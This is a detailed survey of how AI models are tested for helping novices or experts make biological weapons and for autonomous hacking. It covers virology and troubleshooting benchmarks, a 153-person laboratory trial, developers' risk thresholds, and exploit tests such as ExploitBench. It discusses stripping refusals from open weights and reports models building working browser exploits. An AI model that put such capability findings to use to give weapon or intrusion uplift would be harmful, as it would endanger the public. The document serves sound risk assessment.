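Open-weight models have reached a similar level. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's own model, Beam, with twelve other open models on the 107 text-only questions from a revised VCT, on which experts score 21.1 percent. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4 percent, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5, while Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied at 52. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's because the questions differ and leave out images. However, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, cites an evaluation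 of 27 models in which text-only questions were enough to show the main trends.

SecureBio has built three related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with viruses that experts chose as especially worrying. World-Class Biology requires written answers to questions that only a few specialists could handle.

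| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5, before release | Best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% average (21.1% on the revised text-only set) | 52.0%, with images | 56.4%, text only (GLM-5.2) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | median below 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | median below 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
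| World-Class Biology | average below 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

The two organisations ran the tests separately and sometimes used different editions, so small gaps between the last two columns mean little. Both columns differ much more from the human scores. On the pathogen test, the weakest of the 13 open models scored 48.3 percent, and the best five were within one point of each other. A rule against publishing models that beat the typical expert on this test would have blocked all 13.

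Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the pathogen questions, so its raw score is a poor measure of its ability. The effect is more misleading for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals. When OpenAI ran its gpt-oss models on one of its own troubleshooting tests, the released versions scored about zero because they always refused.

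### Other troubleshooting tests

In some tests, the model must find a mistake planted in a laboratory protocol. ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench set of biology tasks, uses published protocols. BioLP-bench works similarly, and the Shanghai laboratory used 800 of its cases, on which human experts score 38.4 percent. Planted errors are easy to produce and mark, but Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, doubt that they resemble the errors people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. By June 2025, models were also scoring near the top of the scale on ProtocolQA. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative.

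OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) to try to test models on problems closer to laboratory practice. The questions focus on the physical steps of protocols that experts had carried out themselves and that models could not have seen online. Experts score about 20 percent.

An older OpenAI test, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, distinguishes tacit knowledge from troubleshooting. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines a tacit question as one that people outside the field could answer only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing the right people. The answer to a troubleshooting question is known only to people who have tried the procedure. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus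 score of 80 percent. OpenAI has never published the questions, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from judging their quality.

Newer tests rely less on invented problems. *K-Bench* (2026), itself a test built from scientists' requests to AI agents, describes a revised LAB-Bench with free-form answers in more realistic settings. It also describes a test from the software company Benchling that uses edits scientists made to published protocols. These edits show what practitioners thought was worth changing, so they are probably a better guide to real laboratory problems than errors inserted for a test.

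The word "tacit" is also now used loosely. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a section on "formal and tacit knowledge" that uses LitQA2, a set of questions whose answers usually require a specific scientific paper. A model that does well on these questions can search the literature, but they don't test knowledge that is missing from the literature.

### Four hard cases

A model can explain manual laboratory techniques, but the user will still have to practise them. Biologists constantly move small amounts of liquid with a pipette, a very precise dropper, and Olvera writes that students sometimes need 50 or more attempts before this works. Practitioners also develop a feel for protocol instructions such as "gently", whose meaning depends on the material and the equipment.

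It is less clear how much protection the need for hand skill gives. The reader who dismissed Aum as incompetent had also worked with DNA, and thought that basic coordination and knowing how to use a pipette are enough for the vast majority of solutions. Ho and Berg add that expert virologists don't seem to rank hand skill far above the other obstacles. The need for hand skill is a real barrier for someone who has never worked in a laboratory, but a much lower one for a science graduate.

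**Noticing a failure.** Every troubleshooting question starts after someone has noticed a problem and described it clearly. In a laboratory, noticing and describing the problem can be the hardest part. An experienced worker may detect a contaminated culture by a faint smell before anything looks wrong, while a beginner's cultures could fail for weeks without the beginner understanding why. A model could help by telling the user what to check at each stage, but only for failures that the model mentions and the user can recognise. None of the tests above measures whether someone can spot a problem that nobody has pointed out.

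**Advice from photographs.** A beginner who can't describe a result might photograph it and send it to the model. High scores on the VCT, where most questions include an image, suggest that this could work, but *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. Its 161 tasks ask for short written answers about the kind of images scientists work with every day, such as gels, microscope pictures and plots of cell measurements. The best two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right only 26.5 percent of the time, and no model got as many as 17 percent of the tasks right on all three attempts. Between 83 and 93 percent of the errors came from misreading the image, most often by miscounting. Lau and colleagues warn that wrong answers can still sound fluent and plausible.

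The difference from the VCT is probably because a VCT question gives the model a written scenario and, in the multiple-choice format, a list of statements to judge, while in VIALS the model has to extract an exact number or feature from the picture by itself. Someone who can't read a gel and sends a photograph asking "what happened?" seems closer to the VIALS situation, but gives the model even less guidance. VIALS also covers drug discovery and other work far from virology, so it doesn't directly measure help with a weapon.

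VCT questions are well framed because virologists wrote them, and a novice might not be able to frame them as well. SecureBio concedes that asking such questions already takes expertise, but argues that manuals, tutorials and the same models can bring a beginner to the point where experts expect people to get stuck. This is plausible for someone who knows that a step has failed, but less so for someone who has misunderstood what the step is for.

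Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a beginner also can't tell good advice from bad. While questioning GPT-5.5, SecureBio's own experts saw it misinterpret a scientific paper and defend the mistake until someone pointed it out. A novice would probably follow the advice without noticing the mistake, which a virologist can catch. However, GPT-5.5 was more likely than the older o3 to acknowledge gaps in its knowledge, which would help a novice more than an expert.

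### Whether written answers can measure tacit knowledge

One objection to all these tests is that if Polanyi's tacit knowledge is what people cannot put into words, no answer key can contain it. On this view, the VCT measures explicit knowledge that is hard to find.

Collins's categories give the test's makers a partial answer. Much of what laboratories treat as tacit is relational, meaning that colleagues share it in conversation but nobody publishes it. Virologists drew on this kind of knowledge to write the VCT, and since people pass it on by talking, a model may be able to pass it on too. Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can become explicit, but says that this happens when scientists work side by side. She thinks analysts have defined the term too narrowly, as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some personal skill is unconscious, so an expert couldn't put it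 into a question or an answer. Teams also hold knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when they split up. According to a George Mason University summary of her views (2024), new technologies, including AI, also require new expertise to solve the problems they create.

A virologist who does well on the VCT has almost certainly spent years in a laboratory, so the score is also a sign of many skills the test doesn't examine, but a model can get the same score without any of them. The model's score is evidence that it gives the advice an expert would give. That isn't enough to support the threshold claim, because a person still has to carry out the advice.

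Ho and Berg conclude that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Such tests are therefore still useful for clearing a model that scores far below the experts with its refusals removed, but the leading open and closed models all score too high to be cleared this way. SecureBio acknowledges in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk remains an open question.

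A more direct test is to give beginners a model and see what they achieve in the laboratory. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* mentions one such trial, with 153 participants, which found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. Although those models already outscored most virologists on the VCT, their expert-level answers did not lead to reliable laboratory work in that trial.

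"Troubleshoots as well as an expert" is a practical release rule in that two assessors could run the VCT and largely agree on the result. But several open models already meet it, so releasing another with a similar score adds little risk. A threshold that could still affect a decision would have to test something current open models do badly, such as reading a beginner's unlabelled images, or measure what people manage to do with the model's help.

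## Help for novices and experts in making biological weapons

A model crosses the novice threshold when it can help people with basic scientific training make known biological agents. It crosses the expert threshold when it can help experienced biologists make new ones. People who worry that AI will help someone make a biological weapon often treat these two thresholds as one.

A model past the novice threshold would enable more people to attempt an attack, and Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is based on this ability. A model past the expert threshold would help far fewer people, but they might produce something with no existing vaccine or treatment. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were treating their most capable models as past the novice threshold but not the expert one. A promise to withhold weights once a model "can help with biological weapons" might therefore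 apply already, or might not apply for years, depending on which threshold its author meant.

### How developers word the two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what novices could have done with the tools available in 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which probably includes a biology undergraduate and excludes someone who has never studied science.

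A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could either enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the class that includes smallpox and anthrax, or carry out the whole production cycle, even for a known agent, through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using both levels at the end of October.

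Anthropic calls the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. The weapon must also have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

Anthropic has reworded CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. The older text described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the policy, the model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons among the policy's recent changes. The new wording looks harder to meet.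 A model that cut an expert team's work from a year to a month without replacing anyone on the team would plausibly meet the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way to reach the equivalent level.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. As of May 2025, its biological level described a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. "Low-resourced" seems to refer more to money and equipment than to training, so the definition could include a skilled virologist working alone. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions of its critical levels in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

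The Frontier Model Forum compared six members' frameworks and found slight variations on one core threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. The members fully agree only that it is important to measure how much a model helps low-skilled people. The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. It does not propose the threshold as a test for publishing weights.

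| Source of the wording | Novice threshold | Expert threshold | Words left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful" help that lets novices create known threats | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or full automation | "meaningful", "basic", "relevant", "highly dangerous" |
| Anthropic | CB-1: "significantly" helping people with basic training to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | CB-2: standing in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | "significantly", "serious potential", "world-leading" |
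| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | "Significantly" assisting a low-resourced actor, with a "substantial" increase in ability to cause mass casualties | No separate level in the Forum's comparison | "significantly", "substantial", "low-resourced" |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Significantly" enabling people with limited expertise | No full consensus | "significantly", "limited" |

The thresholds also differ in which steps they cover. OpenAI's High level requires only that novices create the agent, while CB-1 requires that they also deploy it. Under the Forum's wording, help with obtaining the agent would be enough.

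None of the definitions specifies how many novices must succeed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If ten million people have the right background, the first reading means a thousand new potential weapon-makers and the second means ten million. The range is this wide because "meaningful" is undefined, although "novice" has a rough definition.

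Most of these definitions also leave out trained people who want to make known agents. Microsoft's May 2025 framework did include them, at its Medium level. These people may need the least help to succeed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the Claude users Anthropic banned over possible weapons work were scientists. If they were working on known agents, neither of the usual thresholds would cover the help they were getting.

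### Which models count as past each threshold

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, its leading model of spring 2026, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model's specific advice could save even experts substantial time. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that this model met CB-1 but not CB-2, though it introduced protective measures for both thresholds. In November, the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2.

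OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, on 30 October 2026. It classed the release as High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Rosalind has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's general model. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. Organisations must prove a legitimate purpose to get access.

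Comparing the two versions shows how much refusals affect a test score. On a test of biological risk knowledge that OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and got 63.3 percent right. Rosalind refused 9.4 percent and got 78.3 percent right. OpenAI also scored Rosalind with every refusal counted as a correct answer, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. That score was 85.0 percent, above the 80 percent that OpenAI had set as the "indicative threshold" for High. With this adjustment, Rosalind passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests.

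An indicative threshold is a score, fixed in advance, which suggests that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and recommends a classification to the company's management. Two assessors could therefore agree on every score and still classify the model differently.

The higher of the two scores matters for an open release, because users can remove refusals from published weights. Publishing Astra's weights would give everyone roughly what OpenAI now offers to approved laboratories.

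### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the novice threshold. That uncertainty reflects the limits of the available tests as much as the model's abilities. If a model fails at tasks that any useful assistant would need to do, its developer can rule out that it has crossed the threshold. If beginners with the model complete realistic laboratory work far more often than beginners without it, the developer has good evidence that it has. If a model does well on written tests but nobody knows what beginners could do with it, the developer can't rule out that it has crossed the threshold and doesn't have good evidence that it has.

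The phrase gives no probability, so a developer could use it whether they think the chance that the model has the ability is 10 percent or 80 percent.

OpenAI used the same phrase about Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company described this as a preliminary assessment, not a classification, and was following the approach it had taken to biology in 2025. By the end of October, it was treating Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic took about a year to go from "cannot rule out" for Opus 4 to "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview. Both companies went on to treat a model as past the threshold, though Anthropic did so with a later and stronger model.

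The developer of a closed model can respond to this uncertainty by adding filters and loosening them later if they prove unnecessary. A developer deciding whether to publish weights has no similar option. If it withheld every model that it could not rule out as able to help make biological weapons, it might have to stop publishing its best models. If it withheld models only after this ability was proven, it might already have published a dangerous one.

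Missing evidence can also be treated differently at different thresholds. gentic.news argues that missing measurements bias findings on CB-2 towards "not crossed", because a developer without a suitable test has no evidence that its model has crossed the threshold. With Opus 4, missing evidence counted in favour of caution. Anthropic added protections against both risks for Mythos 5, which makes the bias less dangerous for that model, but this remedy isn't available for published weights.

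### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on the novice threshold comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

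The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction. Together, their tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

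Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because almost nobody finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The table compares their plan with two ways AI might have doubled a much lower rate.

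| True success rates, without and with AI | Expected finishers out of 76 without AI | Expected finishers out of 77 with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4%, as planned | 14 | 31 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 5 | 10 |
| 4% and 8% | 3 | 6 |
| Actual result | 5 | 4 |

A gap of 17 people would have been obvious, but a gap of five is hard to tell from luck. Five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 finishers for the difference to be statistically significant on the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used. If AI really doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the AI group would have 13 or more finishers only about one time in five. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, rather than the rate.

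Only four people in the AI group finished, which is some evidence against a doubling. If the true rate with AI were 13.2 percent, four or fewer would finish only about one time in fifty. But the internet group's five finishers are too few to establish the true rate without AI. If that rate were 4 percent and AI doubled it to 8, the internet group would have five or more finishers about one time in five, and the AI group would have four or fewer about one time in four. Both would happen together only about one time in twenty, but that is not rare enough to rule out a doubling.

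To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Completing the whole sequence is a crude measure, since someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore tracked how far people got across 22 steps, and the AI group did better at 21 of them. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.

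Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models helped modestly. The elevenfold increase in Righetti's scenario lies far outside the interval.

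The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Members of the AI group came to think less of the models' help over the weeks, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

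The internet group's results complicate the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge stops beginners from doing this work. More than half of the group learned to keep cells alive with no help from a teacher or a model, although researchers had expected this to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected.

Someone planning an attack would face obstacles that the participants did not. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project.

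In other respects, an attacker would have an easier time than the participants, who had 156 hours of sessions and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic assumed that attackers would have funding and up to a year. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, more than twelve times what the participants had. An attacker could also use better models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

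### Newer models and expert users

Anthropic ran an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 that is relevant to the expert threshold. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked on one about rare earths. Expert graders gave none of the teams' reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) from Anthropic's system card, which describes the company's tests of the model.

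The time savings look much larger. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Both figures are opinions, since there was no comparison group, and people can misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. The card also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as presenting small variations on existing work as new.

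Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict, and he doubts that this method would catch a real jump in ability before release. A model that saves experts two weeks but exercises poor judgment falls well short of replacing a world-leading specialist, the standard in the revised wording. The decision would have been closer under the 2025 wording, where substantially accelerating existing processes could be enough.

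Written tests of newer models show no sign of a sudden change either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the model scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6 percent for experts. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. In another test, a version without biological safeguards had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers about them, and its rebuilt tools outperformed some of the originals. This is closer to the autonomous research that the Frontier Model Forum lists as a warning sign, though it took place entirely on a computer.

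GPT-Rosalind-6 also did better than its predecessor at legitimate research, scoring 61.3 percent on tasks contributed by practising scientists, compared with 44.0 percent, according to Infobae. These are OpenAI's own results at the highest reasoning budget it tested. An expert with bad intentions would benefit from many of the same skills, which is one reason the expert threshold is hard to define precisely.

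### What outside tests show about open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. The model was probably the most capable open model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct. A model that gave long, useless answers would therefore appear more dangerous on this test than one that gave short, accurate ones.

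The result therefore measures the model's safeguards, not the ability that either threshold describes. It is a poor guide even to how well those safeguards would work after release, because CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. CAISI notes that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The safety organisation SaferAI came closer to measuring biological ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, whereas CAISI saw some refusals. The difference may come from what each organisation asked, since many dual-use tasks look like ordinary research. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, so the model can't be judged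 against a threshold set by its developer.

These findings make it hard to rule out that GLM-5.2 has crossed the novice threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help novices make biological weapons, and GLM-5.2 matches the overall ability of a closed model released seven months after Opus 4. GLM-5.2 also scored more than twice as high as experts on a text-only virology test. But models with similar overall ability may differ in biology, and none of these tests involved novices in a laboratory.

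Tests of its successor, GLM-5.3, have not settled the question. CAISI's September 2026 assessment was about hacking, and so was *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published later that month.

An open model past the novice threshold could also lead to weaker safeguards on closed models. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

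### What would show that an open model has crossed

The most convincing evidence would be a larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial, using the open model in the form an attacker would use. Testers would remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on biology and connect it to suitable tools. OpenAI's framework already calls for fine-tuning in tests of models whose weights the company plans to release. Participants would need more time and better training in using AI, and they would carry out the steps as a single project, again with a harmless virus.

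Someone would also have to define "significant" numerically before the trial began. Suppose the threshold is a tripling of the success rate. The model has crossed it if the whole confidence interval is above three, and has not crossed it if the whole interval is below three. If the interval includes three, the result is inconclusive. By this rule, the mid-2025 models did not cross the threshold under the conditions of Hong and colleagues' trial, because the upper limit of the interval for its main result is 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the same result would be inconclusive.

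Hong and colleagues let their comparison group use the internet but blocked all AI tools, so they measured something close to OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. That design can show whether a model gives novices substantial help, but not how much risk a new release adds when GLM-5.2 and similar models are already public. Measuring that added risk would require a third group that uses the best open model already available.

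Such a trial is too slow to run before every release. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The companies involved released two new models during the eight weeks of the trial. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2, so a trial begun on the day of GLM-5.2's release would barely have finished before the announcement. A developer could instead run one large trial to learn which written test scores correlate with success in the laboratory, then use those tests on later models. OpenAI's framework allows for this, since it uses slower studies, including laboratory trials, to check the results of its automated tests. The developer would need to recheck the correlation whenever models began to help in a new way, for example by watching a beginner through a camera and guiding their hands.

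## Autonomous cyber intrusion: definitions and tests

Hacking is easier to test than help with biological weapons. A laboratory trial needs dozens of volunteers and several months, but a model can attack a practice network by itself, and a program can check whether the attack worked. It is harder to decide what to test, because "autonomous hacking" can mean any of four abilities:

- finding flaws in software
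- turning a flaw into a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants
- moving through a network over many steps, from the first machine to the final goal
- doing these things against defended targets, which have up-to-date software and people or programs watching for intruders

A model can improve a lot at one of these and only a little at another. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may be an example. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

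It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations with access to it recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for these organisations included up to $100 million of free use, so they may simply have searched more. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

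### How the thresholds are worded

OpenAI's framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws.

There are also two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is to invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

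Neither High nor Critical covers finding flaws without exploiting them. The distinction between the two levels also depends heavily on someone's judgment of when a "reasonably hardened" target becomes a "hardened" one.

AI Lab Watch called the High level vague and objected to the word "automating", because a model could make human hackers far more effective before it could work alone. According to TechInformed, OpenAI has also said that a model would be High if it could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. This partly meets the objection, because a model that helps a skilled intruder avoid notice would count under that description but might not under the framework's own text.

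Other developers have chosen different targets. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, included a level for models that can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. Meta's February 2025 framework listed the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected to best-practice standards. It separately listed finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them.

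| Ability | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | "Operationally relevant" flaws, if the model also exploits them | Zero-days of all severity levels, if the model also exploits them | Meta: critical zero-days in popular software |
| Building exploits | Automated, for the same flaws | Working exploits for "many" critical systems | Meta: reliable exploits, before defenders can fix the flaw |
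| Moving through a network | Automated end-to-end operations | New end-to-end attacks from a general goal | Google DeepMind, 2024: automated attacks on organisations with limited security |
| Defended targets | "Reasonably hardened" | "Hardened" | Meta: a network protected to best-practice standards |

OpenAI designed its levels to catch severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One break-in at a small company falls far short of that. Causing severe harm would require repeating the attack across thousands of networks or reaching something that very many people depend on.

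OpenAI's models moved through these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. It also rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was Critical.

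### CyberGym and the tests of finding flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) gives a model the source code of a program and a written description of a flaw in it. The model must produce an input that triggers the flaw, normally crashing the program. The test contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The best systems scored about 20 percent when the test came out, but Epoch AI now considers it essentially saturated, meaning that scores are close to the highest possible.

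CyberGym leaves out what comes before and after the crash. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, because the description says what is wrong. Nor does it have to gain control of anything, and a crash alone is often just a nuisance. (Systems taking the test did come across 34 zero-days along the way.)

Two newer tests also require the model to search for flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 flaws from 139 projects and requires a model to find a flaw, prove that it is real and write a repair. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) has 344 cases from two browser engines and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. During its trial runs, models found three new flaws, and the findings earned a $20,000 reward from Google. Neither test requires a working exploit.

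### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get beyond crashing a program. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with the normal protections switched on. A model can reach up to 16 milestones for each flaw. The first five show only that it can reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes. Programs check every milestone, so no human or AI judge has to interpret the results. The checks for the harder milestones use fresh random values, so a model can't pass by copying an answer.

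Eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code, and most could often trigger the flaw. None achieved code execution in the main version of the test, though GPT-5.5 did so once when run inside OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. In one case it succeeded by a route that Lee and another expert had privately dismissed as too complex to work reliably.

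The cost was also low for an attacker. An average run with Mythos Preview cost $204, and Lee and Brumley ran it three times on each flaw. That comes to about $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any one of them.

The test still makes the attacker's job easier by giving the model a description of the flaw and the official patch, so the model is attacking a weakness that users could already have fixed by updating. Lee and Brumley also don't grade whether an exploit would work on a machine whose software version is uncertain, or whether it would get past security software.

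An ExploitBench score is the average share of the 16 milestones that a model reaches, so a model can get a moderate score without ever gaining control. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, or about five milestones per flaw, and 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Neither model achieved code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on 20 on average.

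The test was useful for measuring the best closed models for only a few months. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen material about these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

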